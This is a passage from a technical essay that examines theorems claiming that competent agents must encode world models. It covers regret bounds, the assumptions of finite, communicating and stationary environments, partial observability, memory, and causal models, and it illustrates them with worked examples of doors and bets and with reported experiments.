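average error ≤ 2t × average of √(P(1 − P)/m) + δ̄/c + terms of order 1/m.

The cutoff can be any number between 0 and ½. A higher cutoff reduces the second term but increases the first, because more bets count as close to even. At d₀ = 0.25, for example, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67.

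The first term shrinks to zero as the number of pushes grows, but the second doesn't. With enough pushes, one can set the cutoff close to ½, where c is close to 1, so the best limit the theorem gives is an average error of about δ̄. No proof could give a better limit, because the average regret of the robot that believes in 35% approaches 0.05 as the bets get longer, while its error stays at 0.05. Under a worst-case bound with any fixed δ below 1, the error would have to go to zero, because a robot whose error stayed fixed would eventually break the bound.

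The theorem also limits only the average error over all transitions. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 could bet perfectly on 1,980 of them and choose the wrong colour every time on the other 20. Those errors could matter a great deal if the 20 include a step that every plan depends on, such as logging in to a website, which is the example Lu and colleagues give. They prefer guarantees for individual transitions for this reason.

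### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent breaks their worst-case assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states, five actions, and at most five possible results for each action in each state. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, using ten agents for each length, each on a different walk. They then gave the agents streak bets of various depths up to 600 and recovered a model from the agents' first moves alone.

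At every training length and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the 2025 theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. At the greatest depth, their mean error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000.

A small mistake about a rare event can make an agent fail almost completely on a streak bet. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.02 but never occurred in training, so the agent believes it is impossible, an error of only 0.02. If the agent must bet either that the transition will occur on a single try or that it won't occur in 600 tries in a row, it will choose the 600. That bet has about a 0.000005 chance of winning, compared with 0.02 for the alternative, so the regret is above 0.999.

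Richens and colleagues also recorded the greatest depth, n, at which each agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The recovered model's error fell roughly as n^(−1/2). This is the rate in the 2025 theorem, but here n measures the agent's ability, which improves with training. Asking the same agent deeper questions had a more limited effect. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 to 0.034 as question depth rose from 10 to 50, and then only to 0.031 at a depth of 600.

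Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents themselves. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 tries of each action in each state. If an action has five equally likely results, estimating their probabilities from 100 tries leaves a typical error of about 0.03. Deeper questions can't remove this error, because they recover the agent's estimates, including any mistakes in them.

These agents were model-based: each counted transitions during its walk, built a model from the counts and planned with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when one is there, even if the agent fails completely at some goals, but not that an agent trained without prediction would acquire a model. The agents also compared the two sides of each bet correctly according to their own models, and recovering a model from an agent that makes mistakes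 in that comparison might be much harder. The environment had only 20 states, so a random walk could cover all of it, which no agent can do in a realistic environment.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test in a world of the same size, with ten agents that also planned using a model built from counts. The recovered probabilities were more accurate for the transitions that their method certified than for the rest. This is expected because the method certifies a transition only if its true probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. In a larger maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

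### An average over which goals?

The average in Nayebi's theorem covers only the diagnostic goals, and Richens and colleagues averaged regret over the goals their algorithm used to query the agent. We can't apply either result if we know only that an agent does well on average across a different mix of goals.

Averaging over all possible goals would not solve this. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 sequences of outcomes. Under a given goal, red could win on any set of these sequences and green on the rest, which makes 2^1,024 goals, or about 10^308. Only 11 of them are counting bets, so an agent could show the wrong colour on all 11 without measurably changing its average. As Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

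The rest of these goals are also poor tests. For a randomly chosen set of orders, red's chance of winning is usually within a few percentage points of one half, so nearly every bet is close to even. At the sticky door, a robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of only about 0.05 over all 10^308 goals, and with 100 pushes the average is less than one in a billion. A robot can therefore achieve a nearly perfect average over all goals of this kind without knowing anything about the door.

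An average can also be misleading when the same answer is usually right. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to one, so the average transition probability is 0.05. Suppose a robot always shows red, betting each time that a transition will be rare. On long counting bets it is wrong at only about 5% of the thresholds, and its average regret over Nayebi's diagnostic goals is at most about 0.05. The model recovered from it is a table of zeros, with an average error of 0.05.

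With 1,000 states, both figures drop to 0.001. Nayebi's theorem still holds for this robot, but the small error isn't evidence that the robot knows anything. An agent's average regret must be well below one divided by the number of states to show that the agent knows more than a table of zeros contains.

Nayebi deals with this problem in his results for agents with incomplete observations. He requires minimum shares of bets that clearly favour each answer, so a constant policy can't score well. His theorem for fully visible environments has no such condition. A tester who knows which transitions are impossible could partly solve the problem by leaving them out. If each action has five equally likely results, a policy that always shows red on long bets then has an average regret of about 0.2.

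## What kind of environment do the proofs need?

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment is finite, communicating (every state can be reached from every other) and stationary (its transition probabilities never change). Nayebi makes the same assumptions for fully visible environments. He defends the communicating assumption by saying that it excludes only worlds with permanently isolated regions. But real machines wear out and some mistakes can't be undone, so some real environments violate this assumption.

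### Finite

The proof relies on the robot returning to the closed door with probability 1 after every push. In a communicating environment, having finitely many states guarantees this, because each attempt to return has at least some fixed positive chance of success.

With infinitely many states, the robot may never get back to the door. Suppose that each time the door opens, the robot ends up one room down an endless corridor. Whatever it does, each step takes it a room farther away with probability 0.6 and a room nearer with probability 0.4. It can reach any room from any other, but its chance of ever getting back to the door is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Each opening before the last push therefore multiplies its chance of winning by 2/3, so the best chance no longer depends on P alone.

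The observer also needs a finite list of transitions to test, and even a small world has a long one. Suppose the observer wants an error of at most 0.01 at P = 0.5 from an agent with no regret. The error bound then requires n − 1 = 0.5/0.01² = 5,000, so the goals have a depth of 5,001. Each try takes two sub-goals, so this depth allows 2,500 tries. A world with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. Testing each one at about 2,500 thresholds takes about five million diagnostic goals. Nayebi's formula, n|A||S|², gives about ten million if n is the depth, which is about twice the number of tries.

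The observer can halve the range with each question and so needs only about 12 questions per transition, or 24,000 in all. But each question depends on the earlier answers, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover all five million goals. For a perfect agent, the error after m tries is at most 1/m, so 100 tries are enough and the total falls to about 200,000 goals.

### Worlds larger than the agent

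Suppose a building has N doors, each with its own probability of opening, unrelated to the others. If each probability can take one of 50 values, all more than 0.02 apart, there are 50^N possible buildings. If a competent policy reveals every probability to within 0.01, no policy can be competent in two of these buildings. Software of b bits can encode at most 2^b policies, so b must be at least N log₂ 50, or about 5.6N, for every building to have a competent robot. One megabyte, or eight million bits, is enough for at most 1.4 million doors. With more doors, nearly all of the buildings have no competent robot that runs on one megabyte of software.

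The 2025 theorem is still true in those buildings, but it implies nothing about what actual robots contain. Any robot that kept its regret low on every deep goal would encode every door's probability, and no robot that small can encode them all. The theorem is more informative as a limit on ability, and Richens and colleagues also use it that way. They infer that an agent in such a world will have to keep learning as it acts, at a rate limited by how fast it can interact with its surroundings.

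A small agent can model an enormous world exactly if the world is regular enough, so the number of states is a poor measure of whether a world is too large for an agent to model. Three hundred light switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, but the rule "each switch controls its own lamp" describes what every setting does.

Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", by contrast, is that in many real problems the agent can't represent the best action for every state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes them as saying that the agent is often "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent has to choose what to remember and what to forget.

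Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more general reason. An agent that is part of its world can't hold a fully detailed model of that world, because the model would have to include the whole agent. But this argument rules out only exact models, and the 2025 theorem is about approximate ones.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. They prove that such an agent, whatever its capacity, can't fully observe its environment, which has infinitely many states. No agent in their framework therefore satisfies the assumptions of the 2025 theorem.

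If real agents are competent only in some parts of their environment, an observer has to know which parts. Lu and colleagues therefore certify a transition only after checking the agent's choices against the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it. They make no claim about transitions that fail the check, because a wrong choice can come from a bad model or from bad planning with a good one.

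### Communicating

Suppose the door is a trapdoor, and the first time it opens, the robot falls into a cellar with no way out. Each push still opens it with probability 0.3. Of the 1,024 sequences of results from ten pushes, only two remain possible: ten failures, or nine failures followed by an opening.

The counting bets no longer work. At k = 0, red needs ten failures, which has probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Green needs nine failures and then an opening, which has probability 0.012. A perfect robot therefore shows red at once, and the observer's estimate is 0. If the trapdoor opened with probability 0.9, the robot would show green at k = 0 and red at k = 1, since a second opening is impossible. The estimate would then be 0.1, an error of 0.8 even though the robot has no regret. The observer can learn from the switching point only whether P is above one half.

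Some comparisons are still possible. Red can win if the first push opens the trapdoor, and green if the first s pushes all fail, so the robot chooses between entering the cellar at once and avoiding it s times in a row.

| Failures needed for green, s | Chance for red | Chance for green | Perfect robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 | green |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.49 | green |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | green |
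| 4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | red |

The switch between s = 3 and s = 4 places P between about 0.28 and 0.32. In these streak bets, red requires a streak of one. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes uses the same comparison to identify transitions so rare that he can estimate their probability as zero. The comparison works for rare dangers, but slowly. If the trapdoor opened once in a thousand pushes, the robot would switch to red only when green required about 6,900 failures in a row.

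If a trapdoor opens more than half the time, no bet on its pushes alone can narrow P further. At the earliest push where an opening would win for only one colour, the door opens with probability P if the robot gets that far. All other outcomes from that point have a total probability of 1 − P, which is smaller, so the colour that wins on that push is the better choice whether P is 0.6 or 0.9.

The observer can get around this if the same building has an ordinary sticky door whose probability of opening is already known. Red now wins if the trapdoor opens on the first push, and green wins if the sticky door opens at most k times in ten. Green's chance of winning is 0.85 for k = 4 and 0.95 for k = 5. If the trapdoor's probability P is 0.9, a perfect robot shows red for k = 4 and green for k = 5, so the observer learns that P is between 0.85 and 0.95. The sticky door serves the same purpose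 as Nayebi's lottery drums. The observer can therefore recover the probabilities of a few irreversible steps this way, but needs different goals from those in the published proof.

The observer also has to query the robot before it falls. Once the robot is in the cellar, no policy has any chance of achieving a goal that involves the trapdoor, so every policy meets the regret bound for such goals.

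Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could have emerged in nature because an animal at risk of death has to succeed without repeated attempts. But if the agent can die, the environment has a state the agent can't leave, so their theorem doesn't cover it unless the description of the environment leaves death out.

### Stationary

The proof uses the same probability P for every push, which is wrong if the hinge loosens with use. Suppose the first push opens the sticky door with probability 0.3, and the probability rises by 0.04 with each push, reaching 0.66 on the tenth. The expected number of openings is 4.8, and a perfect robot switches to red at k = 5. The observer's estimate is 0.5, which is close to the average over the ten pushes but well above the first push's probability of 0.3.

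Deeper goals usually make the estimate more precise, but when P changes over time, they also make it an average over a longer period. If P rises by only 0.0002 per push, the average over m pushes is too high by about 0.0001m. A perfect agent's switching point adds an error of up to 1/m. The sum is smallest at 100 pushes, where it is about 0.02, so goals deeper than that make the guarantee worse.

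A door that changes with the date causes a different problem, because the goals have no deadline and the robot can choose when to push. Suppose P is 0.3 today and will be 0.6 from tomorrow on. The robot should make all its pushes today if it shows red, and wait if it shows green. At k = 3, its best chance of success is 0.65 with red and 0.95 with green. At k = 4, the chances are 0.85 and 0.83. The robot therefore switches from green to red at k = 4, and the observer's estimate of 0.4 is wrong for both days. The chances for the two colours also no longer add up to one, and a robot that wanders at random between pushes is no longer optimal.

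If the state includes the wear on the hinge, the transition probabilities are fixed and the environment is stationary again. But a worn hinge never becomes new, so the environment is no longer communicating. This approach works better for changes that recur, such as a door that sticks every winter, provided the robot can see which season it is.

### Models of part of the world

An agent that does only a few things may need only a small model, even in a world that is very hard to model in full. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden switch. One action resets the switch at random, and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets an unreliable reading. An agent that leaves the switch alone can collect readings indefinitely and become ever more certain, so a model that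 covers every possible course of action needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always resets the switch after at most three readings, only seven degrees of belief can arise. A finite model then predicts everything that will happen, though not what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the 2025 theorem for agents with limited skills. The agents' actions are short routines, such as "pick up the red block". Each routine has an intent, a description of the result it should produce. A state *affords* a routine if running it there produces the intended result closely enough. A state with the robot's hand beside the block affords picking it up, but one with the hand across the room doesn't.

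The theorem is about a deterministic agent in a communicating environment where at least one state affords two routines. They measure the agent's shortfall as V* − V, compared with the best agent that has the same affordances. On a randomly drawn task of limited depth, the shortfall may exceed ζ with a probability of at most q, where q is below one half. These failures must also be independent from task to task. Under these conditions, the policy encodes an estimate P̂ of each transition probability for the afforded routines, and

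Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(mε) / (1 − ρ),

where m is the number of tries in each bet, φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(m(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)). The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately, so a bound on both together should be twice as large. An agent that reliably achieves a limited set of intents must therefore have a partial model that covers them, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the other routines.

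Because the first switch to red may be a failure, the observer now chooses the switching point that contradicts the fewest answers. This choice can be off by many thresholds only if at least half the answers in a long consecutive stretch are failures, which is very unlikely if each fails independently with a probability below one half. With 2,500 tries and ζ = q = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.021 of the true value with a probability above 0.9999.

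The independence condition is hard to accept, because mistakes that come from a false belief occur together. The robot that believes the figure for the sticky door is 35% makes all its mistakes on neighbouring thresholds. In bets on 1,000 pushes, its shortfall exceeds 0.1 on 48 of the 1,001 thresholds, or about 5%. With q = 0.05, the formula gives a probability of less than one in a hundred billion for an error of 0.05 or more, yet the robot's estimate is off by exactly 0.05.

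Khetarpal and colleagues also calculate how much a partial model can shorten a search. If a task has only one solution, L steps long, a planner choosing at random among N routines needs about N^L attempts to find it. Cutting 100 routines to 10 reduces a five-step search from ten billion attempts to 100,000. But if the shorter list omits a routine that the task requires, the search never succeeds. They therefore add a small, adjustable chance of trying routines outside the list.

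They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each routine. In the full-model version, the search considered every routine. In the partial version, the language model first listed the afforded ones, using rules such as "a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it". The search had a budget of four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs:

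| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Simulations needed to find a reward | more than 4 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Steps to finish the task | more than 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Reward when the arm carried out the plan | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
| 7 | Reward when the arm carried out the plan | −0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

With three blocks and a hand-programmed list of afforded routines, the arm finished in two steps, so the language model's lists could still be improved. The experiment is modest evidence that a partial model is useful for planning. It doesn't test whether competence requires one, because Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner its model and never tried to recover one from a policy.

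## What must an agent remember when it cannot see everything?

When an agent can't tell which state it is in, the bets in the 2025 proof no longer isolate a single transition probability. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms that look alike, with a 50% chance of each. A push opens the door with probability 0.8 in the left room and 0.2 in the right room, and a spring then shuts the door. The robot sees only whether each push works. Its chance of winning a bet on the next push is a weighted average of the two rooms' probabilities, and the weights change with every push.

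### Belief states and predictive states

If the first push opens the door, the probability that the robot is in the left room rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the robot's history. *Belief Memory* (2026) credits this definition to a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues.

We can also describe what the robot knows without mentioning rooms. A test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that count as passing, such as "push twice, and the door opens both times". The robot's predictive state lists its probability of passing each test, given its history. After the door has opened once, the next push opens it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

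| History | Belief: left room | Next push opens the door | Next two pushes both open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pushes yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| One opening | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| One failure | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| One opening, one failure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Predictive states are useful because different hidden environments can look the same to the robot. Suppose the doors in two rooms open on 0.8 and 0.2 of pushes, and after every push a silent machine picks the robot's next room by a coin toss. Each push then works half the time, whatever happened before. In another building, both doors open on half of all pushes. The robot's observations follow the same probabilities in both buildings, so if its goals concern only what it sees, the same policies are optimal in both. An observer who watches such a policy therefore can't tell which building's door probabilities are the true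 ones.

Nayebi therefore changes what the theorem has to recover when states are hidden. He defines a world model as any internal mechanism that at least approximately determines the probabilities of tests.

### Bets on future observations

In Nayebi's version of the bets, the robot sets its lamp to green if it expects to pass a test and to red if it doesn't, then carries out the test's actions. If the robot shows the wrong colour with probability w, and the chance of passing is ½ + d or ½ − d, the regret is again w × 4d/(1 + 2d).

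His Theorem 2 averages this formula over many histories and tests. Suppose the average regret is at most δ̄, and a share s of the bets have d at or above a cutoff d₀. On those clear-cut bets, the robot shows the wrong colour with average probability at most δ̄/(sc), where c = 4d₀/(1 + 2d₀). If the average regret is 0.03 and half the bets have d of at least 0.3, that probability is at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75), or 8%.

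This nearly restates the premise, since a robot that wins its bets about the future must be predicting it correctly where the odds are clear. The theorem is attractive mainly because it assumes nothing about the hidden states. It establishes only which outcome the robot favors in each test, and the observer needs bets against lotteries to recover the actual probabilities.

Theorem 4 adds a way to recover how the predictions change. In the table, if x is the chance that the next push works, the chance of two openings in a row is always x − 0.16. After the robot sees an opening, the chance that the following push works is therefore (x − 0.16)/x. An observer could discover this rule by offering lotteries at just two histories, because the chance of two openings is a straight-line function of x and two points determine a line. The lotteries give chances of 0.50 and 0.34 before any pushes, and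 0.68 and 0.52 after one opening.

The theorem covers environments where a finite list of core tests is enough and every such rule is linear. The rule here qualifies, with "opens" and "stays shut" as the core tests, because their probabilities add up to one. The observer needs as many histories as there are core tests, and the histories' lists of predictions must be linearly independent. The error in the recovered rules shrinks as the robot's regret falls and the number of lotteries rises, but it can be large if the histories lead to nearly the same predictions. Once the observer has the rules, it can calculate the chance of any longer sequence without offering new bets on it. Nayebi expects the linearity assumption to hold mainly in restricted settings that can be reset, such as a fixed workflow.

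### When forgetting has a cost

Suppose a sign in the hallway reads "left" or "right", depending on which room the robot is about to enter. Inside, the robot sees the same closed door either way, so only its memory of the sign distinguishes the two histories. If the sign read "left", a push works with probability 0.8 and the robot should show green. If it read "right", the probability is 0.2 and the robot should show red.

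A robot that forgets the sign has the same memory in both cases, so it shows green with the same probability q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the left room and q in the right room, which averages to ½. Its regret in each case is its probability of error times 4 × 0.3/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.75, so its average regret over the two histories is 0.375, whatever q is.

The same argument works for any two histories that end in the same observation. If some test has a chance of at least ½ + d₀ after one history and at most ½ − d₀ after the other, a memory that merges them has an average regret of at least c/2 on that test. Theorem 5 extends this to a distribution over pairs of histories and tests:

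average regret ≥ (share of cases where the memory merges histories that call for opposite clear-cut bets) × c/2.

With d₀ = 0.3, a robot whose average regret is 0.03 can make such mergers in at most 8% of cases. Wentworth's memory argument has a stronger conclusion but requires an exactly optimal agent, while Theorem 5 applies to imperfect and stochastic agents.

The theorem doesn't require the robot to remember its full belief state. After the sign "left", the next push works with probability 0.8, and after one opening in an unmarked room it works with probability 0.68. Green is the better choice after either history, so merging them causes no regret in an even-odds bet. But the robot would need to distinguish them if it could choose between pushing and a lottery in which 75% of the tickets win, because it should push in the first case and draw a ticket in the second. If it had recorded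 the single opening as "I am in the left room", it would push, for a regret of 1 − 0.68/0.75, or about 0.09. *Belief Memory* criticises the memory systems of language-model agents for recording uncertain evidence as settled fact in this way.

Regret also depends on what the agent is compared with. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) compares it with an agent that sees the full state. By that standard, hidden states can be harmless, for example when the same action is best in all of them, but they cause unavoidable regret when the best actions conflict and the wrong one is clearly worse. A robot that never saw a sign wins half its bets on the first push, while one that can see the room number wins 80%. Nayebi instead compares the robot with the best policy that has the same history. The robot that never saw a sign then has no regret, but the one that saw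 a sign and forgot it does, although they win equally often.

Nayebi derives a further result about agents whose average regret on the same bets approaches zero. If the memories of two such agents make only the distinctions that the clear-cut bets require, the memories are the same up to relabelling. But competent agents don't have to meet that condition. A robot that also remembers the colour of the sign does just as well on the bets as one that forgets it, even though their memories don't match.

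### Goals about states the agent can't see

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes instead keeps the transition probabilities as the target. He proves that his theorem for stochastic agents still holds, with the same error bound, when the agent receives only observations.

Suppose the robot can walk between the two rooms but starts without a sign. In a bet on the first ten pushes of the left room's door, red wins if at most k of them work. A robot that moves at random will eventually make those ten pushes, even though it never knows which pushes count. Its chance of winning depends only on its lamp and on the probability that a push on the left door works, so a competent robot's choices reveal that this probability is 0.8. The proof works even if every state produces the same observation.

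For such a goal, the robot has to knowingly control only its opening move, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. But the goal still refers to the true states, so someone who can see the rooms has to judge whether it was met, and the robot has to take "the left room" into account without being able to recognise it.

The robot couldn't have learned the 0.8 from its observations alone. If the two rooms swapped doors, everything it sees would follow the same probabilities as before. It would need help from someone who can see the rooms, such as a trainer who tells it which bets it won.

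Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals mention only observations. When all states look the same, the optimal policies for such goals don't depend on the transition probabilities. He leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

His paper also contains an example in which randomness replaces memory. Two states look alike, and the agent can reach the exit only by taking a different action in each. A deterministic agent without memory always takes the same action in both, so it never gets out. A memoryless agent that chooses at random eventually gets out with probability 1. Even if an agent can eventually achieve a goal without memory, it might need memory to achieve it quickly.

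In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study POMDPs, which are environments with hidden states. They prove that if the environment resets between episodes, any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe.

In the two-room example, resets help by making each push an independent trial with a 0.5 chance of success. Without resets, the first push still has that chance, but ten pushes in one visit usually open the door either about eight times or about two. If the robot starts again in a random room before each push, the number of openings in ten tries follows the binomial distribution for 0.5, and bets can work much as they did at the sticky door. Testing a prediction that depends on a longer history requires that history to occur again, and the wait can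 grow exponentially with its length. Goyal and Yadav therefore accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief state, which adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

### A fork with swapped controls

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove two theorems about the memory of an agent that sees its own position but not which of several environments it is in.

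The first theorem concerns two environments that share a state where they demand different actions. Suppose any nearly optimal policy reaches that state at step t with probability at least ρ, and the right actions there are worth at least g more than the others. Reward t steps away counts for β^t times as much as immediate reward. If the agent's total reward is within ε of the best possible in every environment, it must choose a wrong action at the shared state with a probability of at most

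η = ε/(ρβ^t g).

The right actions in the two environments don't overlap, so the same memory contents can't make a right action likely in both. The distribution of memory contents at the shared state must therefore differ between the environments. The theorem's measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is at least 1 minus the sum of the two environments' η's. If both are 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8.

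A single remembered bit can satisfy this theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the memory contains a transition model. The second theorem does show this, by adding probe goals that are scored only on the next state. Suppose the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for every probe goal to within ε_val, and the probe goals cover all the relevant one-step predictions to within ε_span. Then some decoder can recover the transition probabilities at the current state from the memory, with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span).

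The proof is short. If two histories leave the same memory, they share the same estimates, so their true values differ by at most 2ε_val. A decoder can then pick one history for each possible memory and return that history's transition probabilities. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If a probe goal gives one point when the next push opens the door, the value of pushing is the probability that the door opens. The theorem doesn't show that an agent good at ordinary goals must have a memory this good.

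Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the upper or the lower end, as instructed. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent isn't told which, and the corridor gives no clue. They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight training runs per kind. They then fitted a simple classifier to guess the controls from the network's activations at the fork, and a small network to predict the next cell from the activations and the action:

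| Agent | Success rate | Classifier, first visit | Classifier, later visits | Prediction error at the fork | Error of always guessing the commonest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, observations only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, observations and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
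| No memory, told the controls | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, told the controls | 0.78 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

A recurrent network's memory is an internal state that it carries from one step to the next. The classifier did no better than chance at the first visit, when nothing the agent had seen depended on the controls. Once an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was almost always right. The recurrent network that was given the controls still succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent network's failures may be due to the difficulty of training rather than a lack of information.

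The agents without memory could have done better. The paper puts the ceiling for such agents at 50%, which is correct if they are deterministic, but an agent that randomises can exceed it because its position carries some information about what its earlier actions did. Suppose the agent has to reach the upper end. At the fork and in the arms it chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability, except in the cell next to the lower end, where it always presses "up". With normal controls it can't reach the wrong end, and it succeeds in about 91% of episodes within the limit of 50 steps. With swapped controls it succeeds in 40%, for an average of about 65%.

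The maze also doesn't quite meet the first theorem's conditions. The theorem compares the agent with one built for the environment it is in, and that agent never has to try an arm to learn the controls. By my calculation from the maze's rewards, the theorem applies only if the agent comes within about 0.01 of that agent's performance. Even the best agent that doesn't know the controls falls about 0.02 short in at least one environment, because it has to guess on the first visit. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea that agents use memory to separate environments than for the theorem's exact threshold.

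### A finished model or a way of learning

The classifier's results point to an assumption about when regret is measured. Richens and colleagues measure it from the agent's initial state, and the robot at the sticky door has to set its lamp before its first push. If it bets correctly, it must already have known about the door.

Suppose instead the robot may practise before it sets the lamp. It could then run a simple program that pushes 1,000 times, works out the share of pushes that opened the door, and bets as if that share were the true probability. In the ten-push bet at k = 3, where red is the better colour, the robot would choose green only about once in 10,000. The same program would do well at a door that opens on 60% of pushes, or on any other percentage that isn't too close to a switching point.

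An observer who reads this program before the practice learns nothing about the door, since the robot would run the same program anywhere. The 2025 proof avoids this problem because the two doors require different opening moves, and a deterministic robot with no experience can make only one of them. After practice, the robot's move can depend on what it has seen, so the same program can work for both doors.

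After the practice, the information is in the robot's memory. At k = 3 or k = 4, the robot should bet confidently one way after a record of 300 openings in 1,000 pushes and the opposite way after a record of 600, so Nayebi's memory theorem applies. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two records must bet badly after at least one of them.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) similarly distinguishes an "instance" world model, which covers a particular environment, from more abstract ones. It describes learning as building and refining these models as observations arrive. The counting program has very little abstract knowledge, but it is built on the assumption that every push at a given door has the same chance of success.

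Abstract knowledge can make up for limited practice. After only 30 pushes at the sticky door, the counting robot chooses the wrong colour at k = 3 about 27% of the time. After the same 30 pushes, a robot is wrong only about 8% of the time if it knows that every door opens on either 30% or 60% of pushes and starts out considering both kinds equally likely. But with no practice at all, this robot would bet on the average of the two kinds and show green at the sticky door every time.

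## When does competence require causal knowledge?

The 2025 theorem covers a robot that pursues many goals at one door, which never changes. Suppose instead that the goal stays the same but the surroundings change. Rain swells the wood, a carpenter planes it down, or someone wedges the door open. A robot that knows only how often the door opens can't tell how these changes will affect that frequency. To adjust without more practice, it has to know something about why the door sticks.

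*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment. The paper presents this result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

### Rain, wood and a door

It rains on half of all nights, and rain tends to swell the door's wood. Each morning a caretaker pushes the door once.

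| Variable | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the night | nothing else here | 0.5 |
| Swollen wood | rain | 0.8 after rain, 0.1 after a dry night |
| Door opens | swollen wood | 0.3 if swollen, 0.9 if not |

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the graph is rain → swollen wood → door opens. The probability of any combination is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For example, rain, swollen wood and an open door occur together on 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12% of mornings.

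An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. If the caretaker treats the wood so that it never swells, an intervention written do(wood = not swollen), the door opens on 90% of mornings whatever the weather.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. One in three mornings when the door opens by itself follows a rainy night. If the caretaker wedges the door open every morning, half of all mornings still follow a rainy night.

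### What the 2024 theorem covers

Suppose the robot sets its lamp before the caretaker pushes, green if it expects the door to open and red if not. It scores one point if it is right. The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, possibly after observing some of the variables. Its score, or utility, depends on the decision and the state of the environment. All the variables have finitely many values.

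Most changes the agent must handle are what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each changes a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant, shifting it by a fixed amount or swapping yes and no. A rule like "make the rain depend on the wood" is not allowed, because it would create a loop if the wood already depended on the rain. One would have to know the graph before knowing whether the rule made sense.

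The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and cope without some of its observations. Mixtures make the family very large, since they can produce any probability distribution over the variables.

Regret here is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the agent's, not the fraction used in the 2025 theorem. It must be at most δ under each of these changes. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This includes variables that affect the utility only because the agent observes them, such as a damp meter that has no effect on the door. If δ is small, the policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows may be missing.

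Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables.

### Finding where the lamp changes

The observer knows the list of variables and the scoring rule, but none of the probabilities. To find how often a swollen door opens, the observer tells the robot, "With probability q, the wood will be swollen. Otherwise, the door will be wedged open." When q is near zero, the robot should show green. When q is 1, it should show red, because a swollen door usually stays shut.

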